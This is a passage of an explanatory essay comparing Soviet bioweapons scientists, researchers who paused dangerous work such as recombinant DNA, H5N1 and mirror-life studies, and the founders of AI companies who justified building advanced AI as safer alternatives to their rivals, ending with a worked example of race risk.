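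The suspicion had some basis. The American programme had been real until 1969, and American intelligence had deliberately exaggerated it. Wellerstein reports a talk in which the historian Milton Leitenberg described how the US Army and the FBI used a double agent in the late 1960s to feed Moscow false information, including the claim that a vigorous germ weapons programme was continuing. In the early 1970s, with arms treaties under negotiation, someone realized that this was a very bad idea and cancelled the operation. But the Americans could not expect Moscow to believe them if they said which of the secret reports were false. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov’s Run*, asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

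Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, think the false stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They are right to be cautious, because the Soviet military's files are still closed.

Some Soviet biologists also had their own reasons for wanting the military to take the American threat seriously. From the 1930s until 1964, Stalin and then Khrushchev backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who held that genetics was false, and geneticists could work only by hiding in institutes of physics or chemistry. By 1970 Soviet biology was far behind the West, and good laboratories were scarce. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, saw that the armed forces would pay for it to catch up. He is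 reported to have said that the party would give nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure that Ovchinnikov said it, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons. In 1974, when leading Western biologists called for a pause in some genetic engineering experiments, a public Soviet decree promoted the field for medicine, farming and industry.

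The Soviet programme might have ended too. Zilinskas reports that Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist who wrote the memoir *Biowarrior* (Domaradskij and Orent, 2003), claimed the older programme had achieved so little by the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. If so, Soviet generals were close to Nixon's conclusion that germ weapons had little military use, and the supposed American programme gave those who wanted to continue an argument for doing so. But a secret decree of August 1967, which Garthoff could trace only through an archive index, called for preparations to match the Americans, so at least some of the leadership still wanted the weapons.

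### Cover stories and clearances

Alibek was a military medical student in Siberia in the early 1970s. For a course paper, he studied a wartime epidemic and concluded that Soviet troops had caused it deliberately. His professor told him to forget he had ever said so. But the subject fascinated him, and he came to think that a country facing annihilation was entitled to use any weapon it had. In 1975 a man came from Moscow to interview students interested in infectious disease. The employer was selecting Alibek, who didn't know what he was applying for. The man said the job had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek assumed that this was not the whole truth but was too flattered to care.

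Alibek's posting was a post office box number belonging to a plant that officially made pesticides. The production workers there did not know what the new arrivals were training for. The recruits signed papers describing secret research for defensive purposes, and then a KGB officer called them in one by one. He told Alibek that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the United States had signed it too, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed it as well. The meeting took five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

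Alibek had already seen through two cover stories, pesticides and then "defence", when a KGB officer took him into his confidence. That order probably made him less likely to suspect that the third story was also false.

These briefings were compulsory, and every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended them. Some had found them a crude appeal to patriotic duty, but even these sceptics had no way to check what they were told. The programme had its own clearance, called "F", and a higher classification than nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal. Even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know how the leadership had reached its decisions or how the armed forces meant to use the weapons.

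Compartmentalization also separated the weapons makers from the diplomats. Alibek sat on a commission that drafted answers to American complaints, chaired by a deputy foreign minister who had no official knowledge of the programme. When the Americans named a plant where Alibek had worked, he told the commission that it made pesticides. "You guys really shouldn't bullshit me," said a younger diplomat. Soviet diplomats spoke to Americans constantly but were not officially aware of the programme, and the scientists who worked on it had hardly any contact with Americans.

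### Why people stayed

The KGB's story did not settle Alibek's conscience. He and his friend Vladimir Rumyantsev, another physician, kept discussing it over drinks. "Kan, we're doctors!" Rumyantsev said. "How can we do this?" About four months into the training, Alibek tried to get out. He wrote to his father, a wounded war veteran, asking him to request a transfer, and took a train to a city five hours away to post the letter so that the KGB would not intercept it. The minister of defence replied that the country could not spare the young man, and neither Alibek nor anyone else in his group ever left. Alibek felt trapped, and soon afterwards felt proud that such an important man considered him irreplaceable.

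He also enjoyed the work. He was good at it, promotions came quickly, and his wife stopped asking what he did. By 1988 he was earning as much as a government minister, though he says privileges counted for more than money. That winter he attended a meeting about putting germ weapons on long-range missiles. He did not ask which cities the missiles would hit, and he doesn't remember thinking about the millions of people they would kill.

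Since nobody left Alibek's group, departures cannot explain how its doubts faded. His change looks like socialization, helped by the lack of a way out. His false belief about America seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since he held it when he tried to leave and other things kept him there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, remembered colleagues who barely tried to justify their work. In an interview with Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, he recalled them telling him that they had "a high-paid job" and no reason to change it.

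### Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik took over his institute in the mid-1970s. According to an obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, he understood at the time that all its work would be civilian. He told Urban that nobody explained the real purpose to him directly, and that he worked it out from top-secret documents that reached his desk. In October 1989 he went to France to look at laboratory equipment and did not come home. He said he left because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop it. Alibek remembered him as depressed. He was 51, faced compulsory retirement at 55, and wondered whether he had accomplished what he wanted. Disgust with the work, disappointment with his career, or both could have led him to leave.

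The defection did not persuade his superiors that they had been doing anything wrong. Alibek describes a meeting at which they called Pasechnik a traitor and one proposed killing him. They decided to destroy everything connected with weapons at his institute and turn it into the civilian laboratory they had always claimed it was.

Pasechnik had more influence on foreign governments. Western officials had suspected the programme for years and were already asking for access, but now they had a witness who had run part of it. American and British leaders raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied it. The two sides exchanged visits in 1991, although experts had begun preparing for them in the late 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Alibek later credited Pasechnik's revelations with Gorbachev's decision to end the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the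 Russian president, admitted that it had existed. Pasechnik's exit mattered because he told Western officials what he knew, whereas Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos under an agreement to keep his reasons secret.

### Thirteen visitors and a pile of salt

Alibek joined the Soviet delegation that toured four American sites in December 1991. He had already been pressing to close the Soviet programme, and he had not thought much of the American threat. But a few weeks before the trip, a military intelligence officer showed the delegates satellite photographs of suspicious structures. Alibek began to wonder whether his boss, General Yuri Kalinin, had been right to preserve the ability to make weapons. Kalinin had told another delegate to come back with evidence of American weapons, whatever he saw.

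At Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American programme, the visitors insisted on seeing a round building. It contained a heap of greyish powder, which the hosts said was salt for icy roads. The colonel in charge of the delegation's military members tasted it and confirmed that it was salt. Another officer climbed on a laboratory bench and began taking down ceiling tiles. In Arkansas, another colonel stopped the bus to climb a water tower.

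The hosts' friendliness made Alibek more suspicious. He had been in charge of hiding the Soviet programme from inspectors, and he knew that his own technicians rehearsed their answers. Honest hosts prepare for a difficult visit in much the same way, and the Americans had rehearsed too. Two weeks earlier, Fort Detrick's deputy commander had divided his managers into two groups and had one play sceptical Soviets.

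Alibek was more impressed by things that nobody was likely to have staged. The Americans had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviets had two thousand. Door fittings had rusted, and a notebook in the dust of an old weapons plant had last been used in 1973. Scientists elsewhere in that complex were so absorbed in research on organ transplants that the Soviet biologists talked to them for hours. By then Alibek was convinced that the Americans had stopped making biological weapons, but the military members of the delegation, who had walked through the same buildings, were not.

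Alibek resigned from the army within three weeks of returning to Moscow. He may have stopped because his premise had failed, but much else had changed as well. On the day the delegation reached Washington, its members learned from television that the Soviet Union was breaking up. On the last afternoon, an American official told them that scientists in private companies could earn up to $200,000 a year, when a leading Russian scientist made about $100 a month. Alibek asked if someone with his experience could find a job there. After resigning, he went back to Kazakhstan, where he was born, but he told The Independent that officials there also wanted his knowledge of weapons. He left for the United States later in 1992.

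### How far to trust the defectors

The outline of the story is well established, since Alibek's account matched Pasechnik's and Yeltsin admitted the essential point. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, puts the programme's staff at 65,000, close to Alibek's figure.

The details of Alibek's account are less reliable. Asked about Alibek at the talk Wellerstein attended, Leitenberg said that some of what Alibek says is right and some is not. His main example was the plan for long-range missiles that opens *Biohazard*, which he said the Soviets had worked on and then scrapped. The meeting Alibek describes may therefore have taken place, but the weapon planned there never came into service.

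Alibek also had an incentive to exaggerate the danger. He warns in his memoir that defences against biological attack are dangerously inadequate, and he later worked for an American biotechnology firm alongside his former host from Fort Detrick. This incentive is a reason to be careful with his claims about what the weapons could do, but it gave him much less reason to invent the five-minute talk with the KGB officer, and other scientists remembered similar briefings.

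Alibek says he heard about the treaty when he started, but Pasechnik, who ran an entire institute, told Urban that he learned only after defecting that the work violated one. The treaty was public, and a man in his position had an obvious motive to claim ignorance. But the KGB may have told Pasechnik, a civilian director, less than it told Alibek, a young officer.

The usual remedy would be to compare the memoirs with a good history. Leitenberg and Zilinskas had some Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents for theirs, but they also relied heavily on interviews and on autobiographies by weapons scientists. Where their book agrees with Domaradskij's memoir, he may be the source.

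### Who could have known

Alibek later concluded that the leaders in Moscow knew throughout that the American programme was over, because their excellent intelligence services had found no real evidence that it continued. Zilinskas also thinks that the intelligence chiefs knew but may not have told the people below them. Both men are guessing, and the intelligence chiefs also had the double agent's reports that the programme continued. Leitenberg described the Soviets as completely convinced that it did.

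Whichever is right, the scientists could know that Nixon had renounced the weapons, but they had no way to find out whether he meant it. Soviet secrecy made it much harder to discover that the American programme had ended, because Moscow could hardly demand to search American laboratories without opening its own, where foreign scientists would have recognized the weapons work. Rotblat, by contrast, learned at Los Alamos that there was no German bomb.

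Better evidence about the American threat would not necessarily have made the staff stop work. Ovchinnikov's allies wanted modern biology, Pasechnik's colleagues wanted their salaries, and the officers who toured Arkansas were unmoved by what they saw. For most of the staff, nobody can now tell whether the threat was a reason or a rationalization, because that would require seeing what they did once they learned it wasn't real. For nearly twenty years they had no means of learning this. When some of them were finally able to check, the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is hard to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the collapse.

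## Researchers who refused or paused dangerous work

Unlike the staff of Biopreparat, the Western biologists who called for a pause in genetic engineering in 1974 could publish their worries, argue about them with foreign colleagues, and stop work without a minister's permission. Since then, other researchers have openly refused or paused work on missile defence, influenza viruses, and a kind of bacterium that nobody has yet made.

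### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. By 1974 they could splice frog genes into a loop of bacterial DNA and insert the loop into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which then copied it. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already put off an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*.

In April 1974 Berg met a small group at MIT that included James Watson, and they drafted an open letter. In the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked other scientists to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signers included Herbert Boyer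 and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique, so the signers were asking themselves to defer this work too.

Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. But the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that it was "universally observed". That can only be true of scientists who worked openly, not of those at Biopreparat.

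In February 1975 about 150 scientists (134 by Time's count) met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. After contentious debate, they agreed to replace the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and scientists would still not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines, and laboratories that ignored them could lose their grants.

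The pause therefore delayed a few kinds of experiment by between seven months and two years, while most of the researchers' other work continued. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as the hazards came to look smaller than Berg's group had feared, but the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) finds that American biosafety oversight is still based largely on them.

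### The missile-defence pledge

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Critics called it "Star Wars". In the spring of 1985 the programme began recruiting university researchers. It received about 3,000 inquiries and advertised the response as "immediate and overwhelming".

That summer two physicists at Cornell, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, began circulating a petition against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois. The American Physical Society reproduces the text, in which signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". By May 1986, Physics Today reported, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in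 59 physics departments that the organizers classed as "research departments".

The programme already had 3,000 inquiries, so it could find other people to take the money. The organizers did not need to deny this. APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that physicists who only wanted to refuse the funds could have done so silently, and that a key aim was to tell Congress and the public where scientists stood. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told *Physics Today* that every application would convey an "implicit scientific endorsement" to Congress, whatever disclaimers came with it. Glover makes the same point about scientists who lend respectability to chemical weapons research by joining it.

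Signing the pledge to refuse "star wars" money cost some scientists more than others. In The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985), Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, says of military research, "That's where the money is these days", and adds that other funds were getting tight. A young laser physicist who signed might have given up a career's worth of grants, while a cosmologist who would never have applied gave up nothing. The organizers counted both signatures equally in their totals.

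Ruina, who opposed the programme, also objected to organized resistance on campuses, arguing that it harmed "the fragile academic enterprise". Siekevitz agreed about the harm but replied that the administration had brought politics into research funding first, and that scientists had no duty to accept political money. Ruina had a point, since a junior researcher in a department where most people had signed might hesitate to apply for funding even if they believed in missile defence. But the large new source of money created at least as much pressure to apply.

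The pledge had no end date, and it did not stop the programme. The government renamed the programme and cut it back in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The number of signatures doesn't show how many physicists kept their public promise when their other grants ran out.

### David Parnas

The computer scientist David Parnas had advised the American military since the early 1970s and had no general objection to defence work. In May 1985 the missile-defence organization asked him to join a panel on the computing the system would need. Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, gives the fee as $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

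Parnas's argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* rests on how engineers come to trust a large program. They run it under real conditions, find the errors and correct them. Nobody could do this for missile defence, because only a nuclear attack would reproduce the real conditions. The programmers would also have to guess at the enemy's missiles and decoys in advance, and an attack would be over too quickly for anyone to fix a mistake. The system might work the first time, but no one could have good reason to rely on it.

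The panel carried on without Parnas. The Eastport Study Group (1986) took a favourable view of the software task in a report that the missile-defence organization released in February 1986. Parnas's exit removed the member most likely to object, as Hirschman's theory would predict. But it also gave his objections a much larger audience, through coverage in the United States, Canada and Europe. Parnas (1987) was still answering questions about them two years later in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*. Unlike Rotblat, he left a technical argument that other engineers could check. He gave up a well-paid advisory job but not his profession, which made leaving easier. The United States never built the full system, so nobody has tested his prediction.

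### The influenza pauses

In late 2011, news emerged that two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread more easily among mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Biologists call research that gives a virus new abilities of this kind "gain-of-function" research.

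In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) reports that the only earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States was the one on recombinant DNA.

The two pauses had different purposes. Berg's group wanted to find out how dangerous the experiments were. In *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) write that they paused to explain the benefits of their work, describe their safety measures, and give governments time to review their policies. They were not asking whether to do the work at all.

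The researchers extended their 60-day pause on H5N1 transmission research to about a year. Nearly eight months in, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that researchers whose governments had approved the safety conditions should resume work. The pause ended in January 2013, when 40 of its signers endorsed this position, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). "The greater risk is not doing research," Kawaoka said, as quoted in Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*.

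Kawaoka may have been right, because scientists who know which mutations let a bird virus spread among mammals can look for them in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. But the people weighing that benefit against the risk of an accident had careers that depended on the answer, and they had not said what would persuade them to give up the work for good. Collins, the head of the NIH, and Fauci, the head of its infectious-disease institute, praised the spirit in which the researchers had paused.

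In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with a review of each proposal. By 2019 the reviewers had approved projects in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories.

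President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy. Violators could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. Every American measure since 1976 had failed to reach people who didn't need the funder's money, and the order also addressed this gap. The National Academies sees the order as a sign of federal interest in overseeing some privately funded research too.

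### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. DNA contains right-handed sugars, and proteins are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each, and in principle it would live as an ordinary one does.

A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because organisms recognize one another largely by molecular shape. Immune sensors, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria would have trouble binding to it. It would find less to eat, because many nutrients come in only one form, but it could feed on those that are identical to their mirror images, such as glycerol. If it escaped, it might grow slowly but without limit in people, animals, crops and soil.

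Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018. "It's inherently incredibly cool," Adamala told The New York Times (2024), because it would have meant making "a second tree of life". Mirror cells might also have produced drugs that the body breaks down slowly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for building them, totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

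The push to examine the danger came partly from a funder with no stake in the work. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone at Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, had suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study this and other biological threats. It later brought Adamala and other builders together with immunologists, ecologists and plant biologists, who all spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence that the danger was not real. The evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper said, "We've all done our best to shoot it down. And we failed."

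Adamala and her colleagues then abandoned their mirror cells. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report. They asked funders not to support attempts to make mirror bacteria. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the work should not continue unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. Unlike most of the physicists at Los Alamos or Livermore, they had tested their premise, acted on the result, and said publicly what would change their minds.

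Adamala and Glass also had less to lose than a weapons designer. Both could go on building ordinary synthetic cells, and their proposal would still allow research on small mirror molecules. They write that very few laboratories wanted to make mirror life, and that scientists may be able to get all of its benefits in other ways.

Others have since joined them. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a meeting at Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would pose no severe risks. Two of the scientists behind the original warning wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still pursuing it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. The British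 funding agency had only added mirror biology to a list of research that people might misuse. No major scientific body had adopted a moratorium by February 2026, which disappointed the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who thought a ban on deliberately making mirror life was "a simple ask".

Policymakers are now trying to turn the scientists' restraint into rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations, and its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. In November 2026 mirror life still did not exist, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) put it 10 to 30 years away, the same range the scientists gave in 2024. It may come sooner if AI speeds up research on synthetic cells, as the National Academies thinks it could.

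Some scientists doubt that the threat deserves this attention. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* includes a dissent from the biochemist Andrew Ellington, who questioned both the risk and the value of raising an alarm so early. One expert told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that he didn't take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making such an organism. That is a reason to think the danger is distant, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Uncertainty about immunity is a bigger problem for the case against mirror life. Fady's simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune systems is weaker. He wants laboratories to test immune evasion, which they can do without making anything that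 would help build a mirror cell.

Scientists who agree about mirror bacteria still disagree about the steps leading to them. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could simplify drug manufacturing but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if its makers never put it in a cell. This disagreement will affect far more laboratories than the ban on mirror bacteria does, and scientists will find it harder to show restraint.

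### Conditions for stopping together

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Missile defence | Influenza | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other work or money | Plenty | Some, but getting scarcer | Other influenza research | Ordinary synthetic cells, small mirror molecules |
| Size of the community | Small | Thousands, plus industry and the weapons laboratories | Small | Very small |
| Timing | Before the most feared experiments | After the programme had funds and staff | After the first experiments | Probably a decade or more ahead |
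| Public commitment | Open letter | Signed pledge | Open letters | Article and signed statement |
| Funder able to enforce it | NIH, from 1976 | None, since the funder wanted the work done | US government, from 2014 | Some funders, each for its own grants |

Researchers made a public commitment in all four cases, so making one cannot explain why some efforts achieved more than others. A public commitment probably helps, because people find it embarrassing to break a promise their colleagues have read. But the missile-defence pledge was the most explicit and had by far the most signatures, and the programme continued anyway.

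The funder's position seems to matter more. Influenza research offers the best comparison, because its two pauses involved the same field and many of the same people. The pause that researchers could end themselves lasted a year, while the one the government controlled lasted more than three. The comparison isn't perfect, since the laboratory accidents of 2014 had also made officials more worried. The hydrogen bomb also fits this pattern. Oppenheimer's committee objected early, and few people could design such a weapon, but the government that paid for the work wanted it, and the work went ahead.

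Stopping is easier early on, when few people have built careers on the work and no company is selling it, but the danger is also harder to demonstrate then, as in the argument over mirror life. A small community helps too, because its members can meet in one room, and Adamala's group could invite most of the people who mattered. Stopping early and having a small community do little about people who hide their work. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that deliberation among legitimate researchers will not restrain someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Legitimate researchers who hold back can still keep such a person from inheriting a finished method. But rivals who suspect each other need some way to check on each other's work, and so would AI companies that agreed to slow down.

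Four cases are too few to rank these conditions with confidence. People also remember these cases because the researchers objected publicly. A group that discussed stopping and quietly decided not to would be missing from the table.

### Did stopping cost enough to count?

Critics of Asilomar argue that the scientists accepted a short delay to keep control of their field. The scientists treated the danger mainly as one of laboratory safety, on which they were the experts, and mostly set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The Scientist describes an "elite group" that hoped its guidelines would let the science proceed without undue risk. The criticism fits the influenza researchers even better, because they said openly that they paused partly to explain the benefits of their work.

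Researchers can want to protect both their field and everyone else. Adamala and Glass admit to both motives, writing that synthetic biologists must avoid damaging public trust if they want to go on making discoveries. The Asilomar participants also ended up with less freedom than before, because their proposals led to rules that their main funder could enforce. If the aim is to prevent a disaster, it is better to do so with less personal sacrifice, and nobody would be safer if Adamala had ruined her career.

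What researchers give up also matters because it helps predict how they will behave later. Someone who gives up a project worth little to them has not shown that they would give up a valuable one. The mirror-life scientists gave up a goal that excited them, so their decision is better evidence of that willingness than a cosmologist's signature on the missile-defence pledge. But so far they have not had to turn down a profitable product or watch a competitor build one. Glass thinks someone may eventually face that temptation. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a drug company promising to make mirror life completely safe and saying, "trust us, we'll keep this bio-contained".

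## How AI companies were founded as safer alternatives to their rivals

Several frontier AI companies were founded by people who thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. They decided to build it themselves, usually because they expected a particular rival to do it worse.

### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. The following year Legg told an interviewer that AI worried him more than any other risk this century. He also thought that nobody could say much about making AGI safe until they knew roughly how it would work. He discussed the dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted, which gave anyone who found the risk intolerable a chance to walk away. Lila Ibrahim told TIME that talking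 to Legg had made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job and became chief operating officer.

DeepMind doesn't seem to have been founded as an alternative to another company, since few others were openly trying to build AGI in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, which gave the next founders a rival to oppose.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", probably meaning the concentration of talent, though the original project also began out of fear that someone else would build the bomb first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this and many later emails, many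 of which came out in a lawsuit between the two men.

Altman planned for OpenAI to differ from Google in several ways. A nonprofit would own the technology, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Researchers would receive a stake in Y Combinator's startups, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published, he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk was more worried about Google's DeepMind. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

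Musk fell out with OpenAI and sued it for abandoning its mission. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 without ruling on the merits of that complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), evidence at the trial showed that OpenAI's leaders had set out to keep a single technology giant from monopolizing AI, but soon became absorbed in power struggles among themselves. By 2017, OpenAI executives were worried that Musk "could become a dictator".

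In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic. They said they wanted to put safety first, according to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical account on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it wanted an institution that could "both work with large models and prioritize safety". The document doesn't name OpenAI as the rival, but some of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Presumably they thought OpenAI didn't prioritize safety. Anthropic promised to make every effort not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it generally kept its research on making models more capable unpublished.

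Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two others a month later. In their launch announcement, they promised to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect the work from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. They named no rival, but readers could easily guess that Sutskever had OpenAI in mind. The founders still planned to advance AI's capabilities as fast as they could, provided that safety stayed ahead.

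### The argument in five premises

These founders relied on a fuller version of the "if not us, someone worse" argument. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Others will build advanced AI even if we don't.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
3. Leading the field, or staying close to the lead, gives us influence over how everyone builds it.
4. Our taking part doesn't speed up the race much.
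5. If any of this stopped being true, we would notice and stop.

An engineer who joins one of these companies for the sake of safety relies on the same premises.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Somebody would probably have built advanced AI without OpenAI, since Google already owned DeepMind and had plenty of money. But a delay of even a few years would have given safety researchers more time, so the founders also needed to believe that staying out would not cause a delay. Their emails suggest that it might have, because they seem to have considered top researchers hard to replace. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that "we lack key ideas" and that powerful ideas come from top people. Altman hoped to recruit many of the best fifty or so researchers. When he heard that DeepMind was about to make them counteroffers, he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000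 to $200,000 a year.

The replaceability claim is more convincing for the individual recruits. Most of them already worked in AI, so if they had turned OpenAI down, they would probably have done similar research at Google or Facebook. Some also gave up a lot of money. One member of the founding team took a salary of $275,000 and some stock despite a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. This suggests that the mission mattered to them, though it doesn't show that they were right about it.

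Even if others would build it anyway, as Hans Bethe said of the hydrogen bomb, it doesn't follow that one must build it first.

### Who is safer?

Outsiders can hardly check a founder's claim to be more careful than a rival, and founders are poor judges of their own caution. The order in which the companies were founded gives some evidence, however. If Anthropic's founders were right about OpenAI, then OpenAI, which was founded as a safer alternative to Google, needed a safer alternative itself within six years. Each group may have been more careful than the company it opposed, at least at first. A new company has no customers to lose and no product to defend, so it is easier for it to be cautious than it will be later.

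A new company also starts behind its rivals, which may make it less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also took the opponent's last move into account. This is only suggestive evidence about companies, since the participants were playing a game.

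Anthropic's conduct has changed. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2024 it released a model that it said outperformed rival models on most common tests. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that the company has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling models to Amazon and the military. A company that sells AI can still be more careful than its competitors, but the difference may have shrunk, and the argument depends on how large it is.

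### What joining does to the total risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does. A group of talented researchers is deciding whether to join the careful company.

| What the researchers do | Careful company's chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if the careless company leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
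| Stay out | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Join | 45% | 10% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Join, and the race speeds up | 45% | 11% | 21% | 16.5% |

The total in the top row is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%. Joining moves five percentage points of probability from the more dangerous outcome to the less dangerous one. The two outcomes differ by ten points of risk, so this lowers the total by half a point. If joining also speeds up the race, it adds to the risk whichever company leads. In this example it adds a full point, so joining the careful company makes a catastrophe more likely. If it added half a point, joining would leave the total risk unchanged.

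Researchers at the careful company know when they are ahead, and can reasonably take some credit for it. Any acceleration they cause is harder for them to see, because it happens partly at the other company, where managers they have never met decide to cut a month of testing.

An individual engineer would change all these numbers by far less, but the decision still depends on how much they improve the careful company's chances compared with how much they speed up the race. If the careful company's risk were 18% instead of 10%, joining would reduce the overall risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and almost any acceleration would cancel that out. The kind of work also matters, since a safety researcher who cut the careful company's own risk from 10% to 9% would reduce the overall risk by another 0.45 points, and by more if its competitor copied the method.

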